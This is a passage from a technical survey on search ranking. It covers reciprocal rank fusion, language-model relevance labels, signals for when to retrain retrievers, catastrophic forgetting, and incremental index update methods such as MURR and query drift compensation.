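The cheapest method leaves the ranker unchanged and merges its results with BM25's. Their scores are on different scales, so adding them takes some adjustment. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids this by using only the ranks:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d)

The sum runs over the lists that contain document d, and 60 is a commonly used constant. A document that both lists rank fifth scores 2/65, or 0.031. A document that BM25 ranks first and the other ranker doesn't return scores 1/61, or 0.016.

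The constant makes agreement between the lists count for much more than a high rank in one. Any document ranked 61st or better in both lists will beat a document that is first in one list and missing from the other. This works well when both rankers are reasonably good. If one is very weak, a right answer that only the strong ranker found can rank below dozens of mediocre documents that both returned.

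Fusion also needs the rankers to fail on different queries. Suppose each of two rankers has the right document in its top ten for 60% of queries. If they fail on the same queries, the two lists together contain it for 60%. If their failures are independent, the lists together contain it for 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. The merged top ten can't hold everything from both lists, so the gain will be smaller unless a re-ranker sorts all the candidates.

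The Mr. TyDi results, which came from adding scores instead of ranks, fit this account. Combining BM25 with mDPR gave a significant gain in every language except Swahili and Telugu, where mDPR trailed BM25 by the most.

The overlap between two rankers' result lists is easy to measure without labels. If the overlap is large, fusing the lists can change little. A small overlap is harder to interpret, since the rankers may complement each other or one may be returning irrelevant documents.

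Fusion requires a second index and a second search for each query, but both take little compute with BM25. It is probably still worthwhile with large models, because BM25 outperforms large dense retrievers on AI agents' keyword queries, which suggests that the two kinds of ranker make different mistakes.

### Can language models write the labels?

A synthetic query comes with one presumed relevant document, but other documents may answer it too. A language model can also grade these, and several recent systems train on such grades. *Self-improving data synthesis can scale embedding-model adaptation across domains and tasks* (Lyu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared labels from Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, with the majority vote of seven people on 150 query-document pairs. The model and the majority agreed on relevance for 91% of the pairs.

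Agreement fell to 69% when the labels also had to separate plausible wrong documents from obviously wrong ones. Training uses the relevant documents as positives and the plausible wrong ones as hard negatives. The model put 87 documents in these two categories, and its label matched the human label for 83% of them, so about one training label in six was wrong by this standard.

*Fine-Tuning Small Language Models as Efficient Enterprise Search Relevance Labelers* (Huang, Schussheim and colleagues, 2026) found lower agreement on finer grades in company search. The researchers started with 1,500 internal documents. GPT-4o wrote queries that followed patterns common in real searches, such as an author's name and a file name. BM25 found four more candidate documents for each query, and GPT-4o graded every query-document pair from 0 to 4. The researchers then trained a small model, Phi-3.5 Mini,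 on about 14,000 of these grades.

The test set for both models was 923 pairs graded by trained annotators. For every two documents with the same query, the measure records whether the model and the annotators agree on which document is better, or that the documents are equal.

| Labeller | Agreement with people on pairs of documents | nDCG |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 Mini, untrained for the task | 42.2% | 0.815 |
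| Phi-3.5 Mini, trained on public data only | 42.9% | 0.826 |
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 0.944 |
| Phi-3.5 Mini, also trained on synthetic company queries | 63.8% | 0.953 |

The nDCG values overstate ranking quality because each query has only about four documents, so even a poor order scores high. An agreement of 63% is hard to judge without knowing how often two annotators would agree. The small model does match GPT-4o, at about a nineteenth of the price per token. The second row also shows that distribution shift can affect a labeller, since public data, mostly from web search, hardly improved its labels for company search.

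Labellers can also make systematic errors. Huang and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o tends to avoid the lowest grade, even for documents that are completely off topic. If these documents get the same grade as marginal ones, the ranker doesn't learn to put them lower. Raising every grade by one wouldn't matter, because a ranker learns from the differences between grades.

Some biases come from how the model interprets the task. Lyu and colleagues used a query asking whether paying extra on a mortgage would let the borrower postpone later payments. The model labelled a document explaining why it wouldn't as a wrong answer, because the document didn't help with the plan. A ranker trained on many such labels would learn to rank unwelcome answers low. Other errors come from missing context. On the web, "Juno release date" is about a film, but inside a company Juno may be a project or a colleague.

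Huang and colleagues tested the labels without training a ranker on them, so their results don't show how much these errors matter for search. Lyu and colleagues did train rankers, using a system called SYNTRA that receives about five real queries per task, each paired with a relevant document. A language model writes instructions for generating queries and labels, tries them on a small sample, and revises them when the results don't fit the examples. This revision corrected the mortgage label. On the financial dataset FiQA and the medical dataset NFCorpus, rankers trained with the first version of the instructions did worse than one trained on MS MARCO, while those trained with the revised version did better.

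### What strong models still gain

Adaptation helps a weak ranker more, because it has more to learn. With SYNTRA's data, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 32% higher on a set of legal cases than the same model trained on MS MARCO. Lyu and colleagues also adapted two embedding models that had already been trained on large, varied collections of labels. The table shows the relative change in nDCG@10 on three tasks that have no training sets.

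| Task | BGE-M3 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LeCaRDv2 (legal cases) | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| EvidenceBench (evidence in biomedical papers) | +27.6% | +1.5% |
| SciRepEval Search (scientific papers) | +1.5% | +1.1% |

A 1.1% gain raises a score of 0.5 by only about 0.0055. Some of SYNTRA's example pairs also came from the test data, which may have helped a little. Producing the data took 2 to 11 hours on four consumer GPUs for most tasks, and each target then requires training and maintaining a separate 8-billion-parameter model.

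Larger gains are still possible when a task defines relevance in its own way. Gwon and colleagues used synthetic queries for four datasets to adapt E5, a small retriever that is stronger than the one in their main tests. Its score rose about 15 points on ArguAna, from 0.422 to 0.575, but only 1 to 2 points on each of the other three datasets, which cover medicine and science. The relevant documents in ArguAna are counterarguments, and a few examples can show this to a general model that couldn't work it out from the documents.

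Without human labels, nobody can tell whether an adapted ranker has improved. Suppose the difference in score between the old and new rankers varies across queries with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 100 labelled test queries, the average difference has a standard error of 0.04, so a loss as large as GenQ's 0.105 on Natural Questions would be detectable. Detecting a gain of 0.01 with similar confidence would take about 10,000 labelled queries.

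## When should a ranker be retrained?

When a ranker no longer suits the material, the search engine still returns results without an error message. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia call this "silent degradation" in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026). Retraining can correct the problem, but it can also make stored document vectors useless and lower the ranker's quality on older material. Operators therefore need evidence of a shift before retraining, and they often have to find it without fresh labels.

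### Measuring unfamiliar documents with gradients

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Dense Retrievers Be Updated in Evolving Corpora?*, introduced GradNormIR, which tests new documents before anyone has searched them. It relies on the gradient, a list of how strongly the training loss responds to a small change in each of the model's weights. The norm is the overall size of that list. If it is large, training on the example would change the model a lot. For each new document, the method has four steps:

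1. Encode the document and blank out a random 2% of its representation.
2. Use the result as a query, and treat the eight most similar other documents as relevant.
3. For each of these eight, pick four similar documents from the rest of the collection as hard negatives.
4. Compute the gradient of the contrastive loss for each of the eight, and average the norms.

The loss divides each similarity by 0.05. Suppose a presumed relevant document has a similarity of 0.80 and its four negatives each have 0.60. The document's share of the total in the loss is 0.93, and the negatives' combined share is 0.07. This combined share determines how strongly training adjusts the retriever. If the negatives have 0.78 instead, it rises to 0.73, about ten times as much. The norm therefore tends to be large where the retriever gives different documents almost the same vector, as DPR did with passages about birthplaces.

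GradNormIR flags a document if its norm exceeds the average for 3,000 documents from Natural Questions, a dataset used to train all four tested retrievers. It flags a whole collection if more than half of its documents exceed that average.

Ko and colleagues tested the flags on the labelled queries of ten BEIR datasets. They compared GradNormIR with two other methods, each of which flagged the same number of documents as GradNormIR. One has a language model write a question for each document and checks how high the retriever ranks the document for that question. The other compares a document's vectors with those of familiar documents. The table shows the percentage of relevant documents that were among the first 100 results for their queries.

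| Retriever | All documents | Flagged by GradNormIR | Flagged by generated questions | Flagged by vector similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BGE | 73.5 | 65.0 | 73.8 | 70.3 |
| Contriever | 66.1 | 61.5 | 65.0 | 63.9 |
| E5 | 70.0 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 68.3 |
| GTE | 73.6 | 68.6 | 73.3 | 71.7 |

GradNormIR's flags are somewhat informative, but the average difference is only 4 to 8 points and varies by dataset. With BGE, the rate fell from 60% to 31% on DBPedia, a set of searches for Wikipedia entities, but only from 80% to 79% on FiQA. The generated questions hardly predicted failure, perhaps because a question written from a document is easier to match to that document than a real query is.

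GradNormIR's results for whole collections are less convincing. For Contriever, it flagged seven of the ten datasets, including SciFact and Touché, where Contriever found 98% and 96% of the relevant documents. It did not flag Climate-FEVER, where Contriever found 72%. It did flag TREC-COVID, where Contriever found only 9%, but that figure exaggerates the failure because each query there has almost 500 relevant papers on average, by Thakur and colleagues' count, so the first 100 results could hold at most about a fifth of them. Ko and colleagues also chose the 50% threshold after looking at results on these same datasets.

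The flagged share may be more useful for choosing between models. When Ko and colleagues picked the retriever with the lowest share for each dataset, their pick was the best of the four on five datasets and within a point of the best on four more. On FiQA, it scored almost 5 points below the best.

Computing gradients is slow. With Contriever, 15,000 documents took two hours and 45 minutes on four GPUs, so a million would take about a week. A random sample avoids most of this computation, since 1,000 documents are enough to estimate the share flagged to within about 3 percentage points.

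### Vocabulary, clicks and the age of the index

An easier check is to count how many words in the new documents are absent from the old ones. This would have detected "covid" immediately, but it would miss "Threads", an old word with a new meaning. It can also raise false alarms. DPR worked well on unfamiliar names once it had learned the type of question, so a thousand new product names don't necessarily mean the ranker needs retraining.

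Wu and Yang track how far the index has fallen behind the collection. Their weekly rule for scientific search calls for an update if either of these conditions holds:

- New papers arrive more than three times as fast as in the first four weeks.
- At least 80% of the indexed papers are older than a set age, and the live collection is at least 3% larger than the indexed one.

For an index of 869,902 papers, 3% is about 26,000. Under the rule, eight updates were due over nine months of 2025, seven of them because of a burst of new papers. Wu and Yang did not test whether these updates improved the ranking, and they could not have done so with their training queries, because the known answers to those queries are all older papers. The rule is a reasonable guide to when to index new papers, but it doesn't measure how well the ranker handles them.

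None of these checks can detect concept shift, because a page about last year's tax deadline looks the same after the deadline changes. Clicks can reveal it, since people stop choosing the outdated page. If 40% of searches end in a click on the first result, telling a fall to 38% apart from chance takes roughly 5,000 searches before the change and 5,000 after it. Even a real fall may have another cause, such as a new page layout or a different mix of queries. Comparing only queries that occur in both periods partly corrects for the change in mix. AI agents leave no clicks, so this method may miss a growing share of traffic.

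If an operator can collect a few labels, grading the results for a small sample of recent queries would be enough to confirm or dismiss an alarm from one of the less direct signals.

### Why a new encoder can require a new index

Two equally good dense retrievers can use entirely different coordinates, because applying the same rotation to every query and document vector leaves all the similarities unchanged. Suppose an old model gives a document and a matching query the vector (1, 0), for a score of 1. A new model that rotates everything by 90 degrees gives the query (0, 1). This query vector scores 0 against the old model's stored document vector, although the new model would have scored the pair 1 if it had encoded both.

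The usual solution is to encode the whole collection again. For MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages, vectors of 768 numbers take about 27 gigabytes at four bytes per number. To switch without interrupting the service, an operator needs room for both the old and new vectors. Encoding takes far longer with a large model and a web-sized collection. BM25 and cross-encoders store no such vectors, so retraining a cross-encoder doesn't change the index.

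### How much do rankers forget?

A network uses the same weights for old and new material, so training on data that contain nothing about the old material can overwrite what the model had learned about it. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. For example, DPR lost 17 points on Natural Questions after training on birthplaces.

Lovón-Melgarejo, Soulier and colleagues (2021), in *Studying Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Ranking Models*, trained five re-rankers on up to three datasets in turn: MS MARCO, tweets from 2013, and papers about COVID-19. Their remembering score is

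remembering = 1 − (drop on the old dataset / BM25's score on it)

and it is 1 if there is no drop. They also tried elastic weight consolidation, which estimates how important each weight was for the old data and adds a penalty for changing the important ones. The table shows the two rankers based on BERT. CEDR feeds BERT's word vectors into an older matching network.

| Training sequence | CEDR | CEDR, weights protected | BERT | BERT, weights protected |
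|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO, COVID-19 papers | 0.826 | 1.000 | 0.930 | 1.000 |
| MS MARCO, tweets | 0.510 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Tweets, COVID-19 papers | 0.940 | 1.000 | 0.913 | 1.000 |
| MS MARCO, tweets, COVID-19 papers | 0.771 | 0.891 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

After CEDR was trained on tweets, its score on MS MARCO fell by an amount equal to about half of BM25's score there. Limiting changes to the weights prevented this drop, and CEDR still reached at least 96% of the score that a model trained only on the new dataset achieved on it.

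The remembering score of 0.510 probably overstates how much CEDR itself forgot. These rankers add their own score to BM25's, and when Lovón-Melgarejo and colleagues left BM25 out, CEDR's remembering score for the same sequence was 0.920. Training on tweets may mostly have upset the balance between the two scores. A perfect remembering score can be misleading too. KNRM, one of the older networks, scored 1.000 in all four sequences, but it started out 12% worse than BM25 on MS MARCO, so it had little to forget.

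Gerald and Soulier (2022) found that rankers forget less when new topics have more in common with old ones. In *Continual Learning of Long Topic Sequences in Neural Information Retrieval*, they grouped MS MARCO queries into sequences of 19, 27 and 74 topics and trained BERT and monoT5 on one topic after another. In most cases the result was somewhat worse than training on all the topics together. MonoT5 forgot more than BERT, which they attribute to monoT5's training settings, where all its weights changed at a learning rate 50 times the one used for BERT's main network.

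In a shorter test, BERT's MRR@10 on one topic was 0.285 after training on that topic, then fell to 0.267 after training on a different one. Training on a small amount of new data from the original topic raised the score to 0.273.

Gerald and Soulier also simulated stale labels. For some queries in a topic, they replaced the relevant passage with a similar one during the first round of training and restored the correct passage in the second. MonoT5's MRR@10 on those queries rose from 0.078 to 0.260. On the topic's other queries, which the second round left out, it rose slightly, from 0.282 to 0.296. New labels can therefore improve a ranker on one part of a topic without making it worse on the rest.

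### Leaving the old vectors in place

Yang, Tonellotto and colleagues (2025), in *MURR*, tried to avoid both forgetting and re-encoding. They divided LoTTE, a collection of forum questions and answers, into streams of five sessions in which science, recreation, technology, lifestyle and writing became prominent one after another. In each session, MURR trains the existing retriever further on the newest subject. It also replays 200 training examples from each earlier session. For the replayed documents, an extra term in the loss penalises the distance between the new vector and the stored one:

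loss = ranking loss on new and replayed examples + 0.01 × average distance from the stored vectors

Each session's documents keep the vectors they got when they arrived. The newest model encodes every query, searches all the sessions' indexes and merges the results by score.

MURR had the best overall Success@5 (the share of queries with a relevant document in the first five results), and its lead over each alternative was statistically significant. A model trained from the same starting point on only the newest subject did worst, even compared with a model left unchanged after the first session. The next table shows each method's average relative change in quality on earlier queries from one session to the next.

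| Method | Average of four streams | Stream with abrupt changes |
|---|---|---|
| Model left unchanged | −1.2% | −0.8% |
| Trained on the newest subject only | −2.7% | −6.5% |
| Trained further, no replay | −1.4% | −4.6% |
| MURR | +0.7% | −2.0% |

The averages for MURR and the unchanged model are close and vary a lot between sessions. In the stream where each session had only one subject, the unchanged model kept its quality on old queries better than MURR did, but MURR performed better over the whole stream, including the new subjects.

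Query Drift Compensation also keeps the old document vectors, but corrects the query instead of replaying old data. Goswami, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Query Drift Compensation*, encode the new training queries with the model before and after an update, and average the difference:

drift = average of (new query vector − old query vector)

To search an older index, the system subtracts this drift from the new query vector. If there have been several updates since that index was built, it subtracts the sum of their drifts. For example, if an update moved queries by (0.10, −0.05) on average, a query at (0.50, 0.30) becomes (0.40, 0.35) for the old index. The method corrects only the movement that queries share. If query vectors were spread evenly in all directions and an update rotated them, their average movement would be zero and the correction would do nothing.

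Goswami and colleagues trained an embedding model with 137 million parameters on five datasets, one after another, in the order of the table's columns. Another version, marked "held close", adds a penalty for moving the vectors of the new training texts away from where the previous model put them. All nDCG@10 scores except those in the first row were measured after training on the last dataset.

| Method | MS MARCO | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | FEVER | FiQA | Average |
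|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score right after training on each dataset | 0.402 | 0.547 | 0.715 | 0.728 | 0.344 | 0.547 |
| Old vectors, no correction | 0.348 | 0.504 | 0.591 | 0.682 | 0.344 | 0.494 |
| Everything re-encoded | 0.338 | 0.457 | 0.629 | 0.735 | 0.344 | 0.501 |
| Old vectors, drift correction | 0.384 | 0.525 | 0.675 | 0.750 | 0.344 | 0.535 |
| Held close, drift correction | 0.393 | 0.541 | 0.693 | 0.736 | 0.343 | 0.541 |
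| Trained on all five together | 0.392 | 0.507 | 0.717 | 0.751 | 0.338 | 0.541 |

Re-encoding every document, the way of using the updated model that takes the most computation, improved the average score by less than a point and lowered the scores on MS MARCO and Natural Questions. Re-encoding makes the document and query vectors compatible, but the updated model has lost some of its ability to encode the older documents, and the stored vectors come from the model that encoded those documents best. Goswami and colleagues also found that document vectors had moved further than query vectors, which left the two poorly aligned even after re-encoding.

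The drift correction requires knowing which dataset a query belongs to, because each dataset had its own index and correction. That is easy for a company with separate search boxes for manuals and contracts. With a single search box, the system would have to search each index with a differently corrected query and merge scores that may not be comparable.

Both methods also need labels for the new material. In *CREAM*, Son, Kang and colleagues (2026) update a retriever without labels by grouping incoming queries and documents into clusters and treating the most similar document as the relevant one. They simulated ten sessions from each of two datasets, LoTTE and MS MARCO. The scores are Success@5 in percent.

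| Method | LoTTE | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 40.8 | 50.6 |
| CREAM | 48.6 | 73.7 |
| CREAM without updating the encoder | 46.1 | 65.4 |
| Updates without the clusters | 38.1 | 62.8 |
| Replay with human labels | 45.9 | 76.3 |

Without the clusters, updating the encoder gave worse results than leaving it alone. The retriever was then learning from its own top results, so it was probably reinforcing its mistakes. Even with the clusters, the updates added only 2.5 points on LoTTE. Much of CREAM's lead comes from comparing texts token by token, as ColBERT does.

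### Choosing an update policy

Keeping the model and indexing new documents with it takes the least work, and evidence from real, dated collections supports this policy more than simulations do. Qwen3-Embedding-8B kept its lead over BM25 through a year of changes to LangChain's documentation, and the dense retriever in LongEval's science task showed no sign of getting worse over nine months. Ko and colleagues simulated a more abrupt change than most real collections undergo, adding ten unrelated BEIR datasets to a collection in alphabetical order. An unchanged Contriever fell to about 80% of the recall of models trained on each dataset separately, while updated versions stayed near 90%.

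Updating less often can work better. In the same simulation, GradNormIR triggered an update in six of the ten sessions, and from the sixth session on the resulting retriever did better than one updated in every session. All the versions re-encoded the collection as it grew, so the experiment compares training schedules and doesn't measure the effect of keeping old vectors.

Retraining on all the data, old and new, is the safest way to add new skills without losing old ones. In the experiment by Goswami and colleagues, it matched the best incremental method and required no drift vectors. However, it takes more compute for training and re-encoding, and old labels that have become false stay in the training set unless someone removes them.

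Training on a recent window removes old labels automatically, including those that are still correct. Suppose a shop collects 10,000 labels a month and 1% of the correct ones become false each month. A one-year window holds 120,000 labels, about 5% of them false. A three-year window holds 360,000, about 16% of them false. The better choice depends on how many labels the ranker needs and how quickly they become false, so Seznam uses its older labels only for text models. A very short window is risky. In MURR's comparison, training on only the newest session came last.

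Incremental updates make most sense when re-encoding takes too much compute or the material changes within days. The breaking-news experiment supports this approach, since frequent updates improved the click model. For dense retrievers, the evidence for replay and drift correction comes entirely from simulated streams, whose sudden changes of subject probably exaggerate both the forgetting and the benefit of preventing it. Yang and colleagues plan to repeat their test on LongEval's dated data.

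Under any of these policies, an operator should compare the old and new rankers on labelled samples of both recent and older kinds of query before switching. If retraining raises scores by 5 points on the 20% of queries about new material and lowers scores by 2 points on the other 80%, the average falls by 0.6 points. Testing only on queries about new material would show just the 5-point gain.
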